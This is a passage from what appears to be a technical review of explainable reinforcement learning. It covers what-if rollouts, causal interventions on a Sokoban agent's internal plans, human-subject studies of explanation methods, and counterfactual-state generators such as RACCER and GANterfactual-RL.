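Some of the closest experiments use world action models, robot policies that predict future video as well as actions. *Learning to Use Imagination* (2026) perturbs such a model's internal codes for the near, middle or distant future and measures how many fewer stages of a task the robot completes. Grasping, placing and handing over objects were more sensitive to changes in the near-future codes. This suggests that the robot uses those codes, but a drop in completed stages doesn't show whether its movements followed the altered future or just got worse.

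*From Imagined Futures to Executable Actions* (2026) tests a robot that first imagines a future frame and then infers which action leads to it. The paper replaces the imagined frame with a copy of the current frame, or with a noisy version of it, and finds that performance falls. The imagined frame therefore influences the action, but it works more like an instruction than a forecast of what a candidate action would do, so it would not show what the robot expected from the alternatives.

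Other robots manage without any imagined future. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, trained four variants of one policy on demonstrations of more than 50 two-armed tasks:

| Variant | Average success |
|---|---|
| Learns to predict video, generates none when acting | 91.8% |
| Generates video and actions together | 90.6% |
| Generates video first, then actions | 91.3% |
| Never learns to predict video | 83.8% |

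Learning to predict video helped a great deal, but generating it when acting did not. The variants were trained separately, so the comparison cannot show whether the two that generate video depend on it. Testing that would require altering the video inside a trained robot. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026) calls it "still contested" whether such models must generate the future when they act.

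*Utility-WAM* (2026) measures how a predicted future influences each of a robot's decisions by comparing the action the robot takes with the prediction to the action it takes along a matched path without it. The difference may help, hurt or be negligible. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls a prediction actionable only if it changes what the system does and the result beats a matched alternative. An explanation needs to meet only the first condition, because a false forecast that sends a robot the wrong way is still part of why it went there.

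### A plan inside a model-free agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied this kind of test to an agent with no explicit world model. The agent plays Sokoban, where it can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Its recurrent network runs three times per move, and each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board.

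The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict two things from a square's numbers: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. These probes did far better than ones that saw only the board. Combined across squares, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move. In some levels, the agent seemed to form a short route, find it blocked and replace it with a longer one.

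To find out whether these plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. Without touching the board, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used random patterns of similar strength:

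| Layer | Agent's route: probe patterns | Agent's route: random patterns | Box's route: probe patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% (±32.7) | 56.2% | 31.5% (±13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% (±36.8) | 72.7% | 30.9% (±25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% (±37.9) | 80.6% | 4.1% (±5.4) |

The random patterns' results vary so widely that some must have steered the agent fairly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route makes the agent less likely to take it. The clearest result is therefore for boxes in the third layer, where random patterns hardly ever worked.

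In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed another network of the same design and found that individual channels of its memory hold the plan directly. One channel, for example, is active on the squares from which a box will move right. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold routes cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To control for the difference in the number of channels, they also erased a random 37 of the route channels, which cut the share by 41.3%.

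Taufeeque and colleagues then tried to make the agent take a different next action in 10,000 recorded situations. Editing the channels for box and agent routes worked 88.1% of the time. Using patterns from probes worked 82.5% of the time for boxes but only 20.7% for the agent's own movement. They attribute the lower scores to the probes' reliance on channels that merely correlate with the plan, so a probe can predict behaviour well from signals that don't cause it.

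The highest score, 99.7%, came from channels that only pass the next action on to the output. These channels contain no forecast, so steering an agent successfully does not by itself reveal its reasons. To reveal a reason, the altered part must also represent a consequence, as the box channels do when they mark where a box will go.

The network contains parts of a transition model. Some of its weights move activity from a square to the square a push would lead to, and blocked squares send back negative activity that erases the route leading to them. If two routes compete, both can be active briefly before the stronger one suppresses the other. The suppressed route is a foil from the agent's own planning, which no simulator outside the agent could identify.

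Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activity representing a route in the agent's network does not reflect the route's length. The network extends all routes by a few squares at a time, so the short one usually connects box and target first and is chosen. They used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two paths. Because training penalized the agent 0.1 for each step, a caption to a what-if rollout might reasonably say that it took the short route to save moves. That caption would not describe how the agent chose the route, although it would describe what training rewarded and usually how the agent behaves.

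### Credit for single transitions

A long rollout contains hundreds of predicted transitions. To find out which ones mattered, Li, Lee and colleagues assign credit to each in their May 2026 technical report, *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*. They study an agent that does well in one version of an environment and worse in another. In their main example, a Pong agent scores 21 in the normal game but 15 in a version whose screen sometimes goes black.

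The method replays the worse run with the normal game's transitions at some steps and measures how much of the lost score this recovers. A step's credit is its Shapley value, which is the average amount its replacement adds to the recovered score over all the orders in which the steps could be replaced. Suppose replacing blackout A alone recovers 2 points, replacing B alone recovers 3, and replacing both recovers all 6. A adds 2 if it comes first and 6 − 3 = 3 if it comes second, so its credit is 2.5. B adds 3 if it comes first and 6 − 2 = 4 if it comes second, so its credit is 3.5.

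Long runs have too many combinations to test them all, so the method splits the run in half, discards any block that has no effect and splits the rest again. This works if the harmful steps are few and don't cancel one another out. In Pong, the method traced the lost points to only two blackouts, at steps 536 and 1311, although the first loss did not appear until about step 600. Repairing those two restored the full score.

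This explains why the score fell, but not why the agent chose any of its moves. The "world model" in these experiments is the unmodified simulator, which the agent does not consult when acting. If the agent were a planner, assigning credit for the margin between fact and foil instead of the final score would show which predicted transitions determined its choice. Li and colleagues did not try this, and they leave learned world models to later work.

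### Easier tests and what they miss

Altering an agent's predictions requires access to its workings, so most evaluations of rollouts use weaker evidence. An evaluator can add up the rewards in a rollout and compare the total with the agent's Q-value, but a match proves little because different futures can have the same total. A belief map built up during training would rule out some of those futures, but the agent doesn't use the map to make its decision.

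Comparing predictions with later behaviour tests their accuracy. *GreenWAM* (2026) compares the frames that a robot policy predicted with those its camera recorded after it had acted. In one failed attempt, the policy correctly predicted that the blocks would end up in the wrong order. If it had been checking its actions against the goal, it would probably have chosen different ones, so the prediction may have had little influence on the choice. The policy produces its video and actions together, and the two could agree simply because they come from the same internal state.

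*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recommends changing one action in a sequence and measuring whether the predicted outcome changes. A world model that fails this test is useless for what-if rollouts. But passing it doesn't show that predictions affect the agent's actions, which is what the altered-prediction test checks. An excellent simulator outside the agent would also pass, because the test only checks whether actions affect predictions.

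An experimenter who plants a flaw in an agent knows what the explanation should show. One might train an agent in a grid with a puddle on the lower route, remove the puddle, and check whether the explanation still includes it. A rollout from the real grid would fail because the puddle is gone. A separate explainer trained on the old runs would pass, even though the agent never consults that explainer. An explanation can therefore pass because it draws on the agent's history, whether or not it plays any part in the agent's choices.

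A planted flaw may also have no effect on the agent's return. Li and colleagues made a version of CoinRun in which gusts of wind shortened some of the agent's jumps. In a run of 1,000 steps with ten shortened jumps, repairing two of them restored the full return. A benchmark that required an explanation to mention all ten would penalise a method for correctly leaving out the eight that made no difference.

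### Expectations that language models write down

Language-model agents often write out what they expect to happen before they act, which is a kind of rollout in words. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and added that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it needed the user to say "monkey" first, and moved on to "banana" once the user had. The written plan fits the behaviour, but nobody altered the plan to see whether the behaviour would change too. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) lets agents simulate candidate actions in a world model before choosing one. Its title, which describes the agents of January 2026, suggests that an agent with a forecast available may not use it well. In the paper's illustration, an agent escapes from a locked room after simulating two ways out, a metal door and an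 air vent. An experimenter could change the recorded forecast from "the vent leads outside" to "the vent is blocked", leave the room as it is and see whether the agent still chooses the vent. If it does, the forecast probably did not determine its choice. If it switches, the forecast had some influence, though the agent may have had other reasons that it did not write down.

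## Do what-if rollouts help people predict an agent?

A what-if rollout can help a person predict an agent even if it played no part in the agent's choice. For example, a safety driver in an autonomous car needs to know when the car is about to do something dangerous, and an accurate forecast helps with that however the car makes its decisions. Finding out whether people learn to predict agents from rollouts requires experiments with participants.

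### What an experiment can measure

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers often ask participants only how satisfied or confident they feel. The 2018 survey on the forest grid, for example, recorded preferences alone. They recommend tasks with a correct answer. For a study of rollouts, the main options are:

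| Participant's task | Source of the correct answer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Name the agent's next action | The policy | Guessing is easy if one action is common |
| Pick the true continuation of a run | A longer run of the policy | The score depends on how tempting the wrong options are |
| Predict success or failure | A run to the end | Always giving the same answer may score well |
| Say which reward or goal the agent prefers | The reward function used in training | The agent may have learned something else |
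| Rate satisfaction or trust | None | A high rating is compatible with a false belief |

Predicting the next action is the easiest of these to test, but Gyevnar and Towers point out that agents often take hundreds of actions to reach a goal, so one correct prediction is weak evidence that the participant understands the longer plan. An explanation can also reveal the answer, and a what-if rollout always does, because it shows the agent's own action next to the alternative. Participants therefore have to predict what the agent will do in new situations, without seeing the explanation.

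An accuracy figure also needs a baseline. If an agent goes right in 70 of 100 test states, a participant who always answers "right" scores 70%, while random guessing among four actions would score about 25%. *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested explanations of the form "even if this had been different, the agent would have done the same". Participants who had seen such explanations from one existing method predicted the agent's next action correctly in 68.62% of cases. That would be impressive if the agent used all its actions equally often, but not if it chose one action two-thirds of the time.

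Testing each person twice provides a baseline. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 participants predicted an agent's next move first without an explanation and then with one. This removes differences between people, but the second prediction also benefits from having seen the problem before. Researchers can also ask participants to bet money on their predictions. Before each video in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants bet on whether a robot would succeed, and they lost $2 of their payout each time they bet on success and the robot failed.

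### What the highway agents cared about

COViz, which shows the agent's trajectory beside the one that follows from its second-best action, has been the subject of two user studies, both in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had to work out the preferences of three highway agents. All three agents lost 3 points for a collision, but they earned different rewards for other behaviour:

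| Agent | Changing lanes | High speed | Right-hand lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 5 |

For each agent, participants watched four scenarios and then judged which of two rewards it prioritized, such as those for high speed or changing lanes. They could return to the explanations while answering, so the task did not depend on memory.

In study 1, each participant saw only one kind of explanation. The researchers recruited 147 people and analysed 115, after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast. In study 2, they analysed 49 people, each of whom saw a different kind of explanation for each agent. The average shares of correct judgements were:

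| Explanation | Study 1: group size | Study 1: correct | Study 2: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary clips alone | 27 | 0.31 | not tested |
| What-if videos | 30 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 31 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| What-if videos and reward bars | 27 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The reward bars show how much of each type of reward the agent expects to receive. In both studies, participants did significantly better with videos and bars together than in any other condition. Videos alone and bars alone did not differ significantly in either study (p = 0.22 and p = 0.064). Participants in Study 2 always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped. But the combination's score was almost the same in Study 1, which had no such order, and this suggests that practice was not the main cause.

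To find out whether the foil itself helps, one has to compare the what-if videos with the summary clips, since only the videos include the alternative. The videos scored 0.11 higher, but Amitai and colleagues report no significance test for this difference. The statistics they do report suggest that it may be small. If one pairs every participant who saw videos and bars with every participant who saw only summaries, the former did better in 83% of pairs, counting ties as half. Against participants who saw only what-if videos, the figure is 81%. (These percentages come from dividing the reported Mann–Whitney U statistics by the number of pairs.)

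It is also unclear whether the videos alone beat guessing. The paper describes both videos and bars as better than random, but its main text gives neither a chance level nor the full list of answers. If participants chose between two rewards, guessing would score 0.5, and both explanations scored lower. If they could also answer that the agent cared about both equally, guessing among the three answers would score 0.33, and both explanations would beat it, as the paper says. In a further experiment with randomly sampled moments, however, the paper compares performance with a coin toss, which suggests a chance level of 0.5.

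According to the paper's description, the bars shown alone covered only the action the agent chose, while the combined version added videos and bars for the alternative action. Neither study included a group that saw both sets of bars without video, so it is unclear how much the rollouts contributed to the combination's success.

Videos and bars may nevertheless complement each other. In study 1, the combination helped most with agent 1, which earns rewards both for driving in the right-hand lane and for changing lanes. The car must often change lanes to reach the right-hand lane, so a video cannot easily show whether it did so to get there or to earn the reward for changing lanes. The bars list the two rewards separately. They also come from the network that chooses the agent's actions, which has a separate output for each type of reward, whereas the simulated videos have no effect on the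 choice.

When participants in study 2 ranked the three kinds of explanation, 57% put the what-if videos first and 53% put the combination last, even though the combination had helped them most. One participant called it "too confusing for me".

### Watching the agent in unfamiliar rooms

Frost and colleagues tested whether rollouts can prepare people for situations that the agent did not meet in training. In their method, an exploratory policy steers the agent away from its usual route and then hands control back. The exploratory policy is meant to cover all reachable states evenly, because nobody knows in advance which situations will arise. This was easy in the study because the environment was a small grid of four connected rooms. The researchers wrote a policy that walked to a randomly chosen reachable cell. A more complex environment would require a learned exploratory policy, which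 might miss important places.

Participants watched ten clips of the agent and then answered ten questions about it. One group saw random clips from ordinary runs. Another saw runs that contained "critical states", which here means moments when the agent was most certain what to do. A third saw what the agent did after the exploratory policy had moved it elsewhere. The first two groups' clips came only from the room where the agent had trained, so neither group saw the agent where the test would place it.

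In the first task, the agent started in a different room, where it usually failed. Participants saw the beginning of a run and chose among three continuations: the real one, one that reached the goal, and one that failed in a visibly different way. Each group had ten people.

| Clips shown | Correct continuation | Success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% (10 people) | 63% (19 people) |
| Critical states | 15% (10 people) | 64% (17 people) |
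| After exploration | 36% (10 people) | 69% (21 people) |
| Guessing | 33% | 50% |

Guessing alone would give a score of about 33%, so a score of 4% means that people held a wrong belief. The clips from the training room showed an agent that normally reached its goal, so participants presumably chose the successful continuation. If they did so in 88% of their answers and guessed in the other 12%, a third of the guesses would be right, giving 4% overall. Frost and colleagues say that the baseline explanations seem to have "actively misled" people, and they noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere.

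People who saw the clips after exploration did significantly better than those given either baseline, but at 36% they were barely better than guessing. The clips seem to have removed a false impression without helping people understand accurately how the agent fails.

In the second task, participants predicted whether an agent would reach its goal from each of the four rooms. The differences between the groups were not significant. The 50% chance level is too low a baseline here, because each of the study's two agents could succeed from only one room. If the questions covered the rooms evenly, answering "failure" every time would have been right about 75% of the time, which is better than any of the groups did.

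People's tendency to expect competence also appears in *xSRL* (2024), which compared explanations of single decisions, explanations of the whole policy, and both combined in a simulated navigation task. Participants who saw the combination were right about safe agents 77.4% of the time but about unsafe ones only 60.4% of the time. The gap was larger for those who saw only explanations of single decisions, at 68.9% and 48.1%. Adding explanations of single decisions to those of the whole policy did not improve accuracy for unsafe agents, whose behaviour people most need to predict.

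Frost and colleagues' method also has a limited range. It can help if the agent starts somewhere new but reachable, or if the environment's rules change in only a few places. If the rules change everywhere, for example if every floor becomes slippery, runs from the old environment will look very different from runs in the new one.

### Causal explanations in words

Participants can also learn to predict an agent without watching simulated futures. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) explains an agent that played a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. A person first draws a graph of what influences what. In the StarCraft II graph, supply depots and barracks affect how many soldiers the agent has after training new ones, and soldiers affect how many enemy units an attack destroys.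 While the agent learns to play, a separate program estimates the strength of each influence from the agent's recorded experience.

If a user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks, the program compares the causal chains that follow from the two actions. It also estimates the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice. In the paper's example, the agent has one depot and would need three. The explanation is that a depot is more desirable because the agent needs more of them, and that the goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings.

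The study divided 120 people into four groups of 30. They watched five clips of the game, and those who received explanations could choose which "why" or "why not" questions to ask. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong answer earned 0, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

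| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Which variable the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal chain, detailed version | 10.20 |
| Causal chain, shorter version | 10.90 |

People given the shorter causal explanations did significantly better than people given no explanation (p = 0.006) and people given explanations that only named a variable (p = 0.034). People given the detailed version did not differ significantly from any other group. When Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know", people with the shorter explanations still averaged 10.90 (68% correct), compared with 8.47 (53%) for people without explanations. Half the test clips required participants to combine causal chains they had seen separately, and people did slightly worse on these.

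This evidence is stronger than any for what-if videos alone, because the study compares people who were given explanations with people who were given none, and reports a significant difference on new clips. It still doesn't show that causal sentences work better than videos, since the game, the question and the scoring all differed from those in the COViz studies.

The results also don't show that the causal chains explain why the agent acted as it did. The program's equations predicted the StarCraft agent's next action with an accuracy of up to 94.7%, but the agent was model-free and did not use them. A person had decided in advance which influences the graph could contain. Participants could therefore have learned to predict the agent from explanations that have little to do with how it makes decisions.

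### Recognising a goal in Ms. Pacman

A more recent study asked people to identify what an agent was trying to achieve. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for surviving. The fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive, so it tried to die quickly. Each of 100 participants saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each:

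| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did after a similar moment in training | 53.0% |
| Chart and description of expected rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Heat map of the parts of the screen that affect the next action | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25.0% |

The video did best, and the two explanations that look ahead did better than the two about the next action. This result supports the idea that people learn about an agent's aims by seeing where its behaviour leads. It is not evidence that showing a foil helps, because the video showed only the agent's own behaviour. The four explanations also differed in format, so the video may have done better partly because it was easier to follow than a chart.

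The reward chart mainly helped participants recognise the agent whose goal was to die. They identified it 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only agent with negative rewards, but did little better than chance on the other goals. Participants learned more from the video, even though it only records past behaviour, while the chart is based on the agent's own estimates of future reward.

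Even with the video, participants' accuracy depended on the agent's goal. They were right 69.3% of the time about the agent that hunted pills and ghosts, but only 40.5% of the time about the agent that ate dots, which they often mistook for the hunter. An agent on its way to a ghost eats the dots in its path, so the two can look alike for several seconds. A what-if rollout might help people tell them apart by forcing the agent away from a ghost and showing whether it turns back, but the study did not test this.

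Showing the most likely behaviour can cause other problems when several agents work together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared a summary of how a team coordinates with a display of each agent's most likely sequence of tasks. The 20 participants answered questions about coordination better with the summary. According to the paper, each agent's most likely sequence may not be part of the team's most likely joint behaviour. For example, two robots might each fetch a particular box more often than any other, but never both fetch it in the same run.

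### When the imagined future is wrong

The rollouts in the COViz studies and in those by Frost and colleagues came from the agents' actual simulated environments, so participants never saw a future that the environment would not have produced. Rollouts from a learned world model can show people such futures.

*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) shows how misleading such rollouts can be. A world model generated videos of 15 robot actions that had failed in reality, and three volunteers judged from the videos alone whether each action had succeeded. By majority vote, they called 8 of the 15 successful. None of them ever chose the "unclear" option. With videos from a repaired version of the model, no volunteer called any of the failing actions successful. The test was small, but it suggests that people can't be relied on to notice when a generated video shows a false success.

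In a study with 70 people, Singh and colleagues gave participants explanations from a learned world model, but asked them why an agent had failed rather than what it would do next. The COViz results are therefore best read as an estimate of how much accurate rollouts can help. Errors in a learned model would probably reduce the benefit.

### How far the results reach

| Study | Design | Source of the explanation | Measure | Effect |
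|---|---|---|---|---|
| COViz, study 1 | 115 people in four groups | Highway simulator; bars from the agent | Preferred reward | 0.42 with what-if videos, 0.31 with summaries (no test reported); 0.64 with videos and bars |
| COViz, study 2 | 49 people, each with all three explanations | Same | Preferred reward | 0.40 with what-if videos; 0.63 with videos and bars |
| Frost and colleagues, task 1 | 30 people in three groups | Grid simulator | Continuation of a run | 36%, against 4% and 15%; chance 33% |
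| Frost and colleagues, task 2 | 57 people in three groups | Grid simulator | Success or failure | 69%, against 63% and 64% (not significant) |
| Madumal and colleagues | 120 people in four groups | Causal equations learned from experience; no rollouts | Next action | 10.90 points, against 8.53 without explanations |
| Towers and colleagues | 100 people, each with all four explanations | Recordings from training; no foil | Agent's goal | 53%; chance 25% |

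Most of these groups are too small to detect a modest benefit. If individual scores in the COViz task have a standard deviation of 0.25, a study would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.11 between what-if videos and summaries. Study 1 had groups of 30 and 27. A larger study of just these two conditions would do more to settle whether foils help than another comparison of many kinds of explanation.

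The environments are also simple. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning only in simplified settings such as grids and Atari games. The highway simulator is somewhat more complex, but its agent has only five actions. A few seconds of video can show most of what matters in such settings, but may not be enough for a warehouse robot whose actions have consequences an hour later.

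Nearly all the participants were members of the public who had little time to study the agent. In the Ms. Pacman study, half the participants finished the instructions and all 16 questions in just over 14 minutes. An engineer deciding whether to release an agent could spend days with it and would know, for instance, that success in one room doesn't guarantee success in another. Frost and colleagues suggest testing their method on developers for this reason. Experts might gain more from rollouts because they know what to look for, or less because they can run the simulator themselves.

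Longer training might help the public too. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a course in which people watch demonstrations of one aspect of a robot's policy at a time, such as how strongly it avoids mud, and then predict its path in a new environment. One group also explains its predictions in writing, and another works with erroneous examples. Researchers could test what-if rollouts in the same course by adding them to the demonstrations for some participants.

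Asking people whether an explanation helped is a poor substitute for testing them. In COViz study 1, the summary clips had the lowest accuracy but the highest average satisfaction (5.4 on a seven-point scale), though the differences in satisfaction were not significant. In the crash study by Gajcin and Dusparic, seeing replacement actions made people more confident that they understood the agent's behaviour, but no better at diagnosing crashes. Satisfaction and accuracy sometimes agree, as with the shorter causal explanations in StarCraft, which participants also rated as more complete and satisfying than the explanations that only named a variable.

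The Ms. Pacman participants rated their understanding of the video (3.56 out of 5) and the next-action descriptions (3.50) almost the same, although they were right almost twice as often with the video. With the video, their confidence in an answer was a useful guide to whether it was correct, and answers marked "very confident" were correct 60.3% of the time. With the next-action descriptions, such answers were correct only 20.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

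## Finding faults and correcting behaviour

Predicting that an agent will fail does not stop it from failing again. Suppose a warehouse robot drives past a red pallet that it should have picked up, because every pallet in its training was blue. An explanation could then be useful in three ways:

- Diagnosis: the user works out that the colour caused the failure.
- Changing the surroundings: the user moves the load to a blue pallet, and the same robot picks it up.
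- Changing the agent: a developer retrains the robot on pallets of many colours.

A quiz can show whether a user's diagnosis is right. Testing a change to the agent's environment requires making the change and running the agent again. A retrained agent also needs to be tested on new tasks, because retraining can introduce new faults.

The three uses also require different knowledge of the agent's reasons. Someone who swaps the pallet only needs an accurate forecast that the robot will pick up a blue one. A developer needs to know whether the fault is in the reward, the world model or the policy, because each needs a different repair.

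### Running a world model backwards

A what-if rollout can show what would have happened if the robot had picked up the red pallet. It does not tell the user what would have made the robot do so. The reverse world model of Singh and colleagues is meant to fill this gap. The reverse model predicts the previous state from the next state and the action that led there. The explanation combines it with the agent's ordinary world model:

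1. The user names the action that the agent should have taken.
2. The ordinary world model predicts the state that this action leads to.
3. The reverse model takes the predicted state and the action, and generates an image of the state before.

Singh and colleagues present this image as the situation in which the agent's policy would have chosen the desired action.

The reverse model has almost the same design as DreamerV3's world model. To train it, the researchers reverse the order of each recorded sequence, pair each frame with the action that produced it, and remove the rewards and end-of-run signals. The model then learns to predict what came earlier.

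Nothing in this procedure ensures that the policy would choose the desired action in the generated state. The training objective concerns how well the model reconstructs earlier frames, and Singh and colleagues report no test of the policy's choice. There is an indirect link, because the recordings come from the agent's own behaviour. A reverse model that learned them perfectly would give an earlier state s a probability proportional to

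(how often s occurs) × (how often the agent took the action in s) × (chance that the action leads from s to the next state)

Suppose that going up from either of two states, A and B, always leads to the same next state. The agent went up 90% of the time in A and 10% of the time in B. If A and B are equally common in the recordings, the model generates A 90% of the time. If B is nine times as common, the model generates each half the time, so half the images show a state in which the agent seldom goes up. The recordings also include choices made by earlier, less skilled versions of the policy.

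The explanation can also be uninformative when both models are accurate. In the three-by-three grid, a user might ask why the agent went right instead of up. The ordinary model correctly predicts that "up" leads to the cell above the start. The reverse model then correctly infers that the agent came from the start, where it went right. The image would only show the user the situation they asked about. To be informative, the reverse model has to generate a state that differs from the real one, for example by filling in objects that were usually present in training.

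A simple safeguard would be to pass each generated image through the agent's encoder, together with the agent's memory of the run so far, and check which action the policy picks. Images that fail the check could be discarded before a user sees them.

### The coffee-making trial

Singh and colleagues tested their explanations in a game world based on Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent had to gather ingredients and make coffee from a fictional recipe, which might involve lava or a cow, so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. In each of four tasks, the researchers changed the environment and the agent failed or worked inefficiently.

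All 70 participants watched a video of each task and saw four snapshots from it, including one from the moment when the agent went wrong. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with an image from the reverse model. Participants then picked one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| Tampering | Correct with images | Correct without images |
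|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Obstructed a necessary object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed a necessary object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All tasks | 64.9% | 26.5% |
| Guessing | 6.3% | 6.3% |

The difference was significant in every task. Participants with images took about as long per task as those without (3.55 and 3.68 minutes) and reported less mental effort. The unnecessary object was the hardest to identify, and only one of the 33 participants without images identified it. Someone who knows the recipe has little reason to suspect that object, but an agent may have learned to use it as a landmark.

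The effects are large, but the choice of agents made the task unusually favourable to the method. Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted the agents, training each in surroundings that never changed, so that small alterations would make them fail. The reverse model learned from the same experience, so its images probably showed the kitchen much as it had looked in training, and participants could find the alterations by comparing two pictures.

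The control group had no picture of the normal kitchen. A frame from a successful training run might have helped as much as the generated images, and would not have required a reverse model. A third group shown such frames would have tested this. Using agents trained in many different kitchens would also make the test harder, because there would be no single normal layout to compare with. The image would then have to show which feature of the kitchen mattered to the agent.

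Singh and colleagues hope users could correct an agent by changing its surroundings, but say they did not study this directly. Participants did not move any objects or rerun the agent. In the trial's kitchens, undoing the tampering would have restored the layout the agent knew, so a participant who diagnosed the fault correctly could have worked out how to fix it. In a real warehouse, the user may be unable to restore the old layout and may need to know which other changes would work.

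### Other ways to make a counterfactual state

Several other methods produce counterfactual states, and some of their developers measured what the coffee trial did not. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) defines validity as the share of generated states in which the agent picks the requested action.

The method sorts recorded game screens by the action the agent chose. A generator network then learns to turn a "left" screen into a "right" screen, much as image-editing networks turn horses into zebras. A second network learns to tell generated screens from real ones and to predict which action the agent would take. The generator is trained to produce screens that the second network classifies as real and as matching the intended action, and it is penalised if converting a screen back doesn't restore the original. Generated screens aren't checked against the agent during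 training, so the agent may choose a different action from the one the second network predicts.

The two methods with generated images have fairly low validity, while a search through real states can guarantee it:

| Method | Source of the counterfactual state | Agent picks the requested action |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Reverse world model | Not reported |
| Olson and colleagues | Image generated from an altered internal code | 17–28% |
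| Huber and colleagues | Screen translated from one action to another | 46–70% |
| RACCER | Search through states the agent can reach | 100% of those found |

The first three rows come from different games, except that Huber and colleagues tested their own method and Olson and colleagues' older one on the same Atari agents.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *RACCER*, use the search method. It starts from the real state, tries sequences of actions in the environment, and keeps the states in which the agent picks the requested action. It ranks them by a cost with three parts:

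- the number of actions needed to reach the state
- 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose those actions
- 1 minus the probability that the agent would still pick the requested action on arrival, given chance events along the way

Suppose the parts have equal weight and the number of actions is divided by a maximum of 20. One candidate takes two actions, which the agent would choose with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and works in nine of ten simulations. Its cost is 0.10 + 0.28 + 0.10 = 0.48. Another takes a single action that the agent would choose only 5% of the time, and works in every simulation. Its cost is 0.05 + 0.95 + 0 = 1.00, so the method selects the first. Favouring likely actions matters if, for example, an agent would go to a door after collecting a red key but nearly always collects the blue one. An explanation that mentions the red key would be true but would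 misrepresent how the agent behaves.

The search does not always find an answer. With fully trained agents, it found one for 75% of requests in a grid game about shooting a dragon and 81% in a game about crossing ice. Most of the failures involved actions that a well-trained agent would never choose. With a half-trained agent in the ice game, it found an answer for only 44% of requests. This is a drawback because people most want to diagnose faulty agents. But the translation method also did badly with that agent, with a validity of 20%.

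RACCER also considers only states the agent can reach by its own actions. If someone has removed the stove from the kitchen and the agent can't put it back, the search will never find a state with the stove. A user who wants to change the surroundings needs a search over changes the user can make.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* compares the translation method with three versions of RACCER in a simulated bike-sharing scheme, where the agent moves bikes between five stations. One version searches for changes in the future, and another for changes in the recent past. All four produced an explanation for 99% of the 100 states tested. The translation method needed more than half a day of training but then took less than a millisecond per explanation, while the searches took 35 to 191 seconds each.

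Only 82% of the translated states were possible, while all of the states found by search were. An impossible state might have more bikes at a station than the station can hold. Translation also changed about 69% of the features on average, compared with 31% for the original version of RACCER. An operator would have trouble finding the cause of a decision among 26 changes to a state with 38 features. The work has no user study, so it doesn't show how much this matters in practice.

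### Spotting flawed agents and telling strategies apart

A counterfactual state can help people even if it would not change the agent's action as intended. Olson and colleagues showed people explanations of two Space Invaders agents, one of which could not see the laser cannon at the bottom of the screen. According to Huber and colleagues, the explanations helped people identify the flawed agent, although the method changes these agents' actions as requested only 17–18% of the time. The explanations likely helped because the cannon stayed the same from one image to the next while other objects kept changing, a pattern people could learn from even if no single image was correct.

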